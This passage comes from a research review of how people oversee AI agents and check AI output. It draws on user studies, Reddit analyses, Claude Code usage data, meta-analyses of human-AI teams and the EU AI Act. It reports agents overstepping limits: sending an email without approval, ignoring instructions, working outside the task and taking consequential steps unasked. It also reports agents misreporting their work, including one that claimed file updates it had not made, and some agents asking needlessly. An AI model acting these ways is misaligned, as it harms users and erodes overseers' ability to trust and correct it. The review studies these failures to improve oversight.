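| Planning a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Identifying the right file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

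The students trusted OpenClaw less with the email than with the other tasks, and their wish to be asked first rose almost to the top of the scale. Their wish to check the result by hand did not differ significantly between tasks. They wanted a chance to stop the email, because OpenClaw had sent it without showing it to them. All 20 complained about this. One admitted having told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text.

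In this reaction, which Pochampally and colleagues call "delegation regret", users accept that the agent did the work well enough but regret that it acted without their permission. A milder form appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them. The schedule was useful and a file is easy to delete, so they objected mainly to not having known.

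The researchers argue that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than when the stakes are high. Their evidence is that the submission check, which they classed as the highest-stakes task, got ratings similar to those for the low-stakes tasks. But in that task the agent only told the student which file was right, and the student could check the answer before acting on it. The comparison is therefore between an action and advice, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate reversibility from the other differences between the two tasks.

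The students also rated the email least successful, so some of the lost trust may have been due to poorer work. Quality is a weaker explanation for their wish to give approval, because they rated the schedule second lowest but had little wish to be asked about it.

The exact numbers are only rough estimates, because the participants were 20 students from one department who did the tasks in a fixed order. The result also depends on the version of OpenClaw, and students might have given quite different ratings to an agent that showed them a draft before sending it. But the gap between 4.65 and the other approval scores is very large for a five-point scale, and the difference from every other task was statistically significant.

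### Why trust and approval are different quantities

Users may want to approve an agent's actions even when they trust it, just as a manager may insist on signing every letter that a trusted assistant drafts. Suppose a user thinks an agent gets 95% of its actions right. If it sorts 100 files into folders, the user can expect to move about five of them back. If it sends 100 emails, the user can expect about five bad ones and can't recall any of them. The user trusts the agent equally in both cases but has a much stronger reason to check the emails before the agent sends them.

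A user can also distrust an agent's judgment without wanting to approve each thing it does. Someone who thinks an agent has poor taste in films has little reason to approve its suggestions one by one, since they can easily ignore the bad ones.

Approval would also matter with an agent that followed every instruction perfectly, because people often don't know exactly what they want to say until they see a draft. The student who had told OpenClaw to send the email pointed out that they might have wanted to add or remove some context. And an email to a professor goes out in the student's name, so the student has a claim to decide whether to send it, however well written it is.

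A trust score is therefore a poor guide to when an agent should stop and ask. That decision should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the user would catch it.

### Two results on communication

The two studies seem at first to conflict. Communication was one of the areas Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were most willing to hand over, but the students trusted OpenClaw least with an email.

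Part of the explanation is that "communication" covered five different scenarios: drafting messages, translating, summarising conversations, scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service. The drafting scenario didn't mention sending anything, and a translation or summary may be only for the user. The researchers didn't compare individual scenarios statistically because each had fewer than 60 replies on average, so we don't know how people would have rated an agent that sends emails by itself.

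The questions also differed, since Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of the work people wanted the AI to do, while the students rated how much they wanted to be asked first. The person who wanted an agent to arrange appointments would score high on both. In that scenario, 77% of the usable replies asked the AI to carry out the task itself, but the people who gave them could still want to check the details before it confirms anything.

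Finally, the survey respondents imagined a system that could do the whole job, while the students had just watched a real one send an email they hadn't seen. The two groups probably disagree less than they seem to, but nobody has tested this by asking the same people both questions about an agent that only drafts, one that shows its draft before sending, and one that sends without showing it.

### Doing the task or asking the agent

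If people are warier of actions that are hard to undo, they might choose to do those themselves. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, tested this with 73 undergraduates and a website for managing posts and user accounts. Each student completed 16 tasks, which involved reading, creating, updating or deleting records. One group had only the ordinary menus and forms. A second group could also ask an AI assistant to do the work. A third had the same choice but was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

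The students with an assistant did not avoid using it for deletions. They averaged 0.39 chat turns per deletion task, the same as for reading a record, compared with 0.35 for creating one and 0.25 for updating one. The differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086), and the theory would have predicted fewer turns for deletions than for the other tasks.

This is weak evidence that people ignore risk. The records belonged to an experiment, so a mistaken deletion had no consequences for the students, and they were following instructions to delete. The measure is also crude, because a student who needed three messages to explain one deletion counts for more than a student who delegated two deletions with one message each. Dizon and colleagues describe the result as inconclusive, because people may handle risk by using an assistant more carefully rather than less often.

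A student who asked the assistant to delete a named user had already given permission by asking. The deletion also left little for the student to discover afterwards, whereas OpenClaw's email contained wording the student had never seen. After each successful action, the website took students to the relevant page so they could see the change.

The clearer finding is that students differed a great deal in how much they used the chat. About half of the variation lay between students, and some who were told to rely on the assistant hardly used it. Dizon and colleagues conclude that delegation reflects the user more than the task. Pochampally and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that trust depends on the task. Both could be right about their own experiments. Dizon and colleagues used sixteen similar housekeeping tasks on one website, which left little room for the task to matter. The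 tasks in the other study, such as finding a date in a folder and writing to a professor, differed in many ways.

The researchers didn't measure students' general disposition to trust machines, which might explain the differences between them. Some may also have preferred clicking to typing. Those told to rely on the assistant averaged 5.7 clicks per task, compared with 10.0 for those without one, but they weren't significantly faster. An assistant that saves effort without saving time will appeal to some people much more than others.

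### Checkpoints that OpenClaw users kept or resented

People who run an agent on their own files and accounts have more to lose than participants in an experiment. Ma and colleagues collected Reddit posts about OpenClaw from 31 January to 26 April 2026 and kept 73,093 in which people described using it themselves. A language model labelled each post with what the writer cared about, the part of the agent involved, and whether that concern had been met. The researchers also read a sample of 240 excerpts closely.

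They distinguish three ways of overseeing an agent:

- A gate is a limit that the user sets beforehand, such as a rule that no message goes out without a person's approval.
- A record lets the user see what the agent did.
- A request is a question that the agent puts to the user in the middle of the work, and the work waits for the answer.

Users spoke well of approval steps and records of what the agent did. One had a rule for outgoing messages that "nothing sends without a human", and otherwise left the agent alone. Another was delighted with an interface that showed the agent's steps as it worked.

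Approval requests caused problems, especially when they were for something users thought they had already approved. One user asked how to stop a computer from repeatedly asking permission for things "I am asking it to do". Another ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where the approval messages never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to approve each step by hand.

A gate can also produce requests, since someone still has to approve each outgoing message. The difference seems to be that the user in the first example had chosen the one decision worth making, while the others had to answer questions they found pointless. Ma and colleagues go too far when they say that checking before or after the work "cost nothing", because reading a log or a draft takes time, even if nobody in the sample complained about it.

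The evidence for this distinction is also thinner than the total of 73,093 posts suggests, because it comes mainly from about 40 of the excerpts, which one researcher coded in discussion with colleagues. Figures from the full set of posts partly support it. In posts about approval and other points where a person can intervene, 68% of writers had their concern met, compared with 55% in all posts. When the main outcome was the work of supervising the agent, 29% did. The categories themselves partly explain this gap, because people seldom write about the effort of supervision unless there is too much of it.

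Fewer than 3% of the posts were mainly about points of human intervention, while 13% were about what the agent consumed and what it cost. Many users controlled the agent by deciding what it could access. One ran it on a rented server so that it couldn't touch personal files. Another planned to use only models on their own machine for internal material. Others were giving the agent more access, including one who was getting it a phone number and a debit card.

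Unlike approving actions, limiting an agent's access still works when the user isn't paying attention. But it blocks useful actions as well as harmful ones. For example, an agent without access to an email account can't send emails the user wants sent.

### Asking too little and asking too much

Agents can get this wrong in both directions. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, mostly from communities for programmers and people who run their own models. They found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't expected, and sorted these into 23 categories. The table shows the categories most relevant to approval and checking.

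| What the agent did | Share of the failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed or expected course | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have carried on | 1.2% |

Users on Reddit complained more than three times as often about agents that failed to ask as about agents that asked needlessly. Failing to ask may not be the more common problem, though, because someone who loses a day's work is more likely to post about it than someone who has to click "yes" ten times. When Mittal and colleagues described the 23 failures to 73 experienced users, the share who had met each one was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit.

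Two of the larger categories limit what approval can achieve. Approving a plan does little if the agent then does something else, and a user who checks only the agent's report will miss any failure it leaves out. In one of the posts, an agent claimed to have updated 15 files when one of them had not changed. A record protects the user only if it comes from something other than the agent's summary, such as a list of the files that changed. One of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents sensibly asked a subscription agent to cancel a service and then show proof.

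The 73 users also rated how serious each failure would be and how easy it would be to notice. They thought the more serious failures were harder to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only found it plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for, but the difference could also arise because people can only report failures they noticed. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the ranking of individual failures is uncertain.

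### Approval and interruption in Claude Code

The company that runs an agent can see what users do, so it doesn't have to rely on what they remember or choose to post. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses this kind of usage data to study Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval.

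New users automatically approve all of an agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. For users with at least 750 sessions, the figure is more than 40%, according to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary of the report. The summary also says that users interrupt the agent more often with experience, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%.

News reports differ on the second change, the rise from 5% to 9%. The Decoder's heading says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", while Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says that they interrupt more often. Both descriptions are defensible because the rise is small in percentage points but large in proportion.

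The two trends are compatible. A user who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing it, but a user with automatic approval has to interrupt. Experienced users may therefore have moved from approving every step to watching and interrupting when something looks wrong. That would match the OpenClaw posts, in which people objected more to having to answer questions than to being able to see what the agent was doing. But the figures don't show how closely anyone was watching, because a user who turned on automatic approval and walked away would look the same as one who read every line and saw no reason to interrupt.

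Anthropic says the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may just be changing the default to suit preferences they already had. The figures could also rise without any user changing. Suppose 100 new users approve automatically in 70% of their sessions and 500 others do so in 10%, for an average of 20%. If all of the first group keep using the product but only 100 of the second group do, the average rises to 40%.

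This kind of selection is plausible here. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the report came out in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged more than four a day. These heavy users probably differed from the typical newcomer from the start. Following the same people over time would show how much each person changed.

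A developer's own records are still valuable because they cover real work on a scale that no experiment can match. Anthropic can link a user's Claude Code sessions and follow a piece of work from start to finish. Its data from other companies' products cover a wider range of agents, but Anthropic can't link the individual actions into a sequence. The Claude Code data therefore give a better picture of how oversight changes, but only for one product made for programmers, whose work is often easier to test and undo than a sent email.

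But the records measure reliance rather than trust, and they don't show whether the actions that users let through were right. A rise in automatic approval could mean that users have learned what the agent does well, or that they have grown complacent. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many approved actions were mistakes and whether users interrupted bad actions more often than good ones. Outsiders also can't check the analysis without access to the data, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in people giving its agents more to do.

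Anthropic concludes that users give models less freedom than the models can handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The Decoder reports the comparison behind this conclusion. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 minutes. But METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent may finish the same task much faster. The model also succeeds only half of the time on tasks of that length, so users who won't leave it to do them alone aren't necessarily trusting it too little.

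## Which outputs need human review, and whether review catches errors

In human review, a person checks an output or approves an action before it takes effect. Review takes time and helps only if the reviewer notices the mistakes. Whether to check an output, like whether to check an agent's action, depends on how often the system is wrong, what is at stake, and who the reviewer is.

### When a review is worth its cost

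A simple comparison of costs and benefits brings these things together. A review is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the output contains an error, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches an error if there is one, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *c* is the cost of the review. The rule is an illustration, not a published standard, and the numbers in the table are invented.

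| | Client email | Internal summary | Client email, as an over-trusting user sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error (*p*) | 2% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Chance of catching it (*d*) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss if it gets through (*L*) | $500 | $5 | $500 |
| Expected benefit of review | $6.00 | $0.30 | $1.50 |
| Cost of review (*c*) | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Worth reviewing? | Yes | No | No |

The summary is five times as likely as the email to contain an error, but an error in the email would do a hundred times as much harm. Someone who chose what to review based only on how much they trusted each output would check the summary and send the email without reviewing it.

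The last column shows the cost of misplaced trust. The user skips a check that would have saved $4 on average, because they believe one email in 200 contains an error when the real figure is one in 50. The check is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 0.67%, and the user's estimate is 0.5%.

Experience may not correct the estimate. Someone who has a 60% chance of noticing each error has about a 30% chance of finding none in 100 of these emails. If they then stop reviewing, they will learn about later errors only when a client complains.

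Too much distrust also costs money, though less in this example. A user who checks 100 internal summaries spends $200 to avoid about $30 of losses. The checks would save more than they cost only if the error rate exceeded 67%.

The rule leaves out one thing that turns out to matter a great deal, which is that reviewers sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. If *f* is the chance that they spoil a right output and *K* is the loss when they do, the condition becomes

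*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K* > *c*

### Whether reviewers improve on the system

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did alone and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, much like reviewing its work.

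People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on Hedges' *g* (Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples). But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

| | Combination against the better of human or AI alone (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
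| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, and in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance because it is based on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks include a lot of routine work that AI can do while the person supplies the idea, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each did the whole task.

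Someone deciding whether to review an AI's output needs to know whether a person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, not whether they do better than the better of the two, because the alternative to review is using the output as it is. When the AI was the better of the two, these comparisons are the same, and people's involvement made the results worse. When people were better, the combination beat even them, so it beat the AI by more. On average, then, people improved on the AI's answers if they were better at the task than the AI was.

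Two tasks from one set of experiments described in the same meta-analysis show how this happens. The participants came from the same pool, and the AI was equally accurate on both tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the birds, the AI alone got 27 in 100 wrong and people with AI got 10 wrong. People must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, and more if they spoiled any right answers, so *d* is at least 63%. With the hotel reviews, they spoiled more answers than they corrected. If they corrected 8 of the AI's 27 errors, for example, they must have spoiled 12 of its 73 right answers. This kind of review isn't worth having even if it is free, at least when both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

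The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35).

The second figure is more negative than the −0.23 of 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap and almost none of the studies are the same, so the difference doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI. Only 171 of the new effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents found, read and coded the papers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. The agents also left out preprints, so the newest models are less likely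 to be covered.

In the newer studies, AI alone clearly outperformed people on decision tasks and did about as well as they did on creation tasks. If people improve on a system's output mainly when they are better at the task than it is, human review of AI decisions may be getting less useful even as people rely on those decisions more.

Dividing the work between people and AI may work better than having a person review all of it. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to support a conclusion. In the 2026 data, combinations with some division of labour did better, both against people alone (*p* = 0.005) and against whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*p* = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments, because studies that divide the work may differ from the others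 in many ways.

The two analyses seem to disagree about explanations. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displaying the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002). This could happen even if people got no better at finding errors, because an explanation that makes people accept more of the AI's outputs, right or wrong, will improve their results whenever the AI is better than they are.

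### Experts miss errors too

Most participants in these experiments weren't professionals reviewing work in their own field, so *d* might be higher for people who are. The medical evidence is mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. That implies a *d* of about 0.75, better than the 0.6 in the example above, but the missed errors still caused considerable harm.

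Experts may also abandon their own correct answer. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians replaced their own correct decision with the computer's wrong one in 6% of cases.

Knowledge of the subject seems to reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* cites experiments by Logg and colleagues in which people with expertise in forecasting favoured algorithmic advice less than others did, and infers that untrained overseers may defer to a system more than experts do. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes a more direct test, in which radiologists read mammograms with help from an AI system. Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all showed automation bias.

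For people who know little about the subject, *d* can be much lower. In Kim and colleagues' small study of ChatGPT users, participants ended up agreeing with 9 of its 13 wrong answers, which puts *d* at about 0.3. The client email would still be worth reviewing at that rate, because the benefit would be about $3, but it would not be worth reviewing if *d* were below 0.2.

### Making people think before they accept

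An interface can raise *d* with cognitive forcing functions, which make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. For example, it can ask users for their own answer before showing the AI's, or make them wait before the AI's answer appears. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance significantly more than the simpler approach of explaining the AI's recommendation.

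People performed better with the systems they liked less, as they did with the first-person hedges in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment. The benefit went disproportionately to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning people who enjoy thinking hard. They are presumably not the people most likely to accept an answer without reading it.

Forcing functions also raise *c*, the cost of each review. Suppose one raises *d* from 0.4 to 0.6 and *c* from $2 to $3. The net benefit of reviewing a client email rises from $2 to $3, so the extra step is worth it. Reviewing the internal summary already costs more than it saves, and the extra step increases that loss. This is a reason to reserve forcing functions for a few important decisions, where users may also resent them less.

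### Who checks AI work on the job

Knowledge workers seem to check AI output less when they trust the system more. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot at work at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of that use. Workers with more confidence in the AI tended to apply less critical thinking to its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills did more to verify and refine it (as summarised in THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking*, 2025).

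The rule predicts this pattern, since a lower *p* makes a review less worthwhile and a higher *d* makes it more so. Checking less may have been sensible, if workers were more confident in AI on tasks that it did well. We can't tell from the survey, because workers reported their own thinking and nobody measured whether the output was right. The survey also doesn't show that confidence caused the lack of checking, despite the headline.

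The link with self-confidence is awkward for employers, however, because the workers least sure of their own skills may let the most output through unchecked. Under the rule, these workers shouldn't spend time on a check they can't do well, but somebody else may still need to check the output.

Anthropic studied users' conversations with its chatbot, Claude, instead of asking users what they do. Its *AI Fluency Index* compared 1,209 conversations in which Claude made an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool, with 8,621 in which it did not. When Claude made an artifact, users were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (by 3.7) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (by 3.1). The Decoder adds that users gave more precise instructions at the start of conversations with artifacts.

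Anthropic suggests that polished output may look as if it doesn't need questioning, which is plausible and fits the evidence on length and style. But users can also check output in ways that wouldn't appear in the conversation, such as running a program or taking a report to a colleague.

Surveys in 2026 gave very different pictures of how common checking is:

- Nearly nine in ten of over 400 US engineering professionals and students verify AI outputs before relying on them, according to Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026), which reports a survey by Omni Calculator.
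- About a third (35%) of over 1,000 US workers said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it, in a Resume Now survey reported in Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026).
- Only 24% of 2,000 UK workers verify AI answers before proceeding, and 39% had acted on answers that proved wrong or unsuitable. These figures come from a survey that the technology publisher O'Reilly released as *Employee AI Use Is Moving Faster Than Training and Governance* (2026), as reported by Cawley (2026), in *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem*.

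Engineers may well check more than other people, because a wrong calculation can bring down a structure and they know how to redo it. The survey questions also differ, so someone who checks important answers and ignores trivial ones could truthfully say both that they verify outputs before relying on them and that they only occasionally review them. We would need to know whether workers are skipping $5 checks or $500 checks, and none of these surveys distinguishes the two. Some sponsors also have something to sell. O'Reilly offers training, and its survey found that 35% of the workers had received none.

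In a survey reported in Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 66% of employees said they had used AI output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

Checking AI work takes time, which helps explain why people skip it. Cawley (2026), in *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work*, reports a survey of 8,316 workers by the AI company Use.AI. In the survey, 39% said that checking AI work had taken longer than doing the task themselves, another 34% forwarded AI work unchecked, and 58% had no rules for checking. When checking takes longer than the task, doing the task without AI may be a better way to save time than skipping the check, because it also avoids the AI's errors.

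The person who would do the check also isn't always the person who would suffer from the error. Head Topics' *UK Workers Spend Seven Hours Weekly Correcting AI Errors* reports that, in a survey of 2,000 UK workers for Arden University, employees spend nearly seven hours a week correcting or redoing work that colleagues produced with AI, yet 84% of AI users say AI saves them time. Both can be true if AI saves the sender time and a colleague has to fix the result. In the email example, a check costs $2 but saves an employee who would personally bear only $50 of the $500 loss an average of $0.60, so they will skip it even if their trust in the system is perfectly calibrated.

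### Four ways to choose what to review

An organisation can review every output, only those with high stakes, only those the system flags as uncertain, or a random sample. The meta-analyses don't compare these schemes, so the table only shows what each would do under simple assumptions. In the example, an office produces 100 client emails and 900 internal summaries a week, with the error rates, losses and costs given earlier. The system flags half of the outputs that contain errors and a tenth of those that don't.

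| Scheme | Outputs reviewed | Email errors caught (of 2) | Summary errors caught (of 90) | Cost of reviews | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 | $1,450 | $1,450 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 1.2 | 54 | $2,000 | $580 | $2,580 |
| By stakes (all emails) | 100 | 1.2 | 0 | $200 | $850 | $1,050 |
| Whatever the system flags | 137 | 0.6 | 27 | $274 | $1,015 | $1,289 |
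| Random tenth | 100 | 0.12 | 5.4 | $200 | $1,363 | $1,563 |

**Reviewing every output** catches the most errors, but here it costs far more than it saves. It is also the scheme most likely to tire reviewers. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* says that people rely too much on automation when they are tired, overloaded or under pressure, particularly in repetitive tasks. Reading a thousand routine outputs a week is repetitive. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* reports that employees complain of mental fatigue from endless checking, although an AI company commissioned that research.

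If fatigue cut *d*, the share of errors a reviewer catches, from 0.6 to 0.3, someone reviewing everything would catch only 0.6 email errors a week. A fresh reviewer who read only the emails would catch twice as many. Adding trivial checks can therefore increase the number of serious errors that get through.

**Choosing outputs by stakes** is the cheapest scheme in the example, and it needs no confidence estimates from the system. It leaves the 90 errors in the summaries uncorrected, which is fine as long as each one really costs $5. But people reuse documents, and if someone copies a wrong figure from a summary into a contract, the loss may be a thousand times larger. The person who decided that summaries didn't need review could not have foreseen this. The most important outputs can also be the most specialised, so the reviewer on duty may be unable to judge them.

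**System uncertainty.** Flags are most useful for revising *p* for each output, after which the rule applies as before. In the example, 36% of flagged summaries contain an error, but checking one is still worth only $1.07. An unflagged email has a 1.1% chance of an error, but checking it is still worth $3.36. The flags therefore shouldn't change how the office handles summaries or emails. They would matter for a report in which errors were as common as in the summaries but an error cost $20. Reviewing such a report would be worth $4.29 if the system flagged it and $0.70 if it didn't.

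A scheme like this depends on informative flags. Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's internal confidence was a useful but imperfect sign of whether it was right, so confident errors will go unflagged. Reviewers may also take the absence of a flag as reassurance. The article on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, describes a study in which a computer marked suspicious areas on mammograms. When an image was ambiguous and the computer had marked nothing, a significant number of the mammogram readers took that as a reason not to call the patient back.

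**Random sampling.** Reviewing a random tenth of outputs catches very few errors, and here it costs more than it saves. It is useful because it helps the office estimate *p*, by giving users some of the feedback they otherwise lack. The other schemes can't do this as well. An office that reviews only emails learns nothing about its summaries, and one that reviews only flagged outputs will overestimate how often the system is wrong.

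The sample shows only the errors that reviewers notice. In the example, they would find errors in 6% of the summaries, and the office would have to divide by *d* to get the true 10%. If the reviewers grew tired and found errors in only 3%, the office might conclude that the system had improved and start to trust it more. Sampling also reveals rare errors slowly. It would turn up about one bad email every eight weeks.

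A sensible office would probably review every email and sample a few summaries to check whether its assumptions still hold. Sampling 18 summaries a week would add $36 to the cost.

None of the schemes works if the reviewer can't recognise an error. Only 13% of the workers in the Arden University survey felt confident that they could identify fake sources in AI-generated documents. The others may still be able to, since anyone can look up a reference to see whether it exists. For other errors, the office needs a different reviewer or a check that takes less knowledge, such as running a program or recalculating a total.

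### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

Some organisations will have to consider the law as well as cost. The EU AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring and credit. According to *Beyond Automation*, an article on responsibility in medicine, Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

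Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a system should be able to stay alert to automation bias, their own tendency to over-rely on it. They should also be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and disregard, override, reverse or interrupt it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

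These duties do not apply yet because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 addresses *d* in the rule but sets no minimum for it. A company could train its reviewers to recognise automation bias without finding out how many errors they catch. Awareness alone may not help much, since general warnings had little effect in the experiments on trust. The duties in Article 26 look more promising to me, because a reviewer with enough time, knowledge and authority can act on an error.

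### When review becomes a formality

Human review can become a formality. *Beyond Automation* warns that automation bias can turn a clinician from an independent evaluator into a "procedural confirmer" of the machine's output. Similarly, if 98 of every 100 emails in an office are fine, a reviewer who approves them all without reading them will seem right almost every time and may never hear about the other two.

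Review that is only a formality can be worse than no review. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* argues that oversight can give a false sense of security when overseers fail systematically, and adds that no general assessment of their reliability is available. People may also take less care when they expect someone to check the work after them. If the error rate in emails rises from 2% to 4% because staff rely on the reviewer, a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors leaves a rate of 2.4%, which is higher than it was without review. The reviewer would have to catch half the errors to bring the rate back to 2%.

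A good deal of human review fails to catch errors, and calling for "a human in the loop" does not solve that problem. Workers do like the idea of oversight. HRD's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* reports a survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI at work, in which only 17% thought AI could run on its own with minimal human involvement. Seventy percent wanted a person involved, but half of those chose "light review", which could easily become review that catches nothing.

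But the argument counts only against review with a low *d*. In the bird experiment, people corrected most of the AI's errors. *Check the box!*, a study of people choosing job applicants with an AI tool, found that how intensively they verified its output affected the quality of their decisions, and that both the tool's design and the organisation need attention. How well review works therefore depends partly on the employer.

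An employer can estimate the share of mistakes a reviewer catches (*d*) by mixing drafts with known mistakes into the reviewer's pile and counting how many the reviewer finds. The employer then removes any planted drafts the reviewer missed before they go out. A reviewer who finds 30 of 50 planted mistakes has a *d* of about 0.6, give or take 0.14, as long as the planted mistakes resemble real ones. If the reviewer finds only 5 of 50, the employer should change the reviewer, allow more time, assign fewer items, or replace the review with another safeguard, such as limiting what the system can do.
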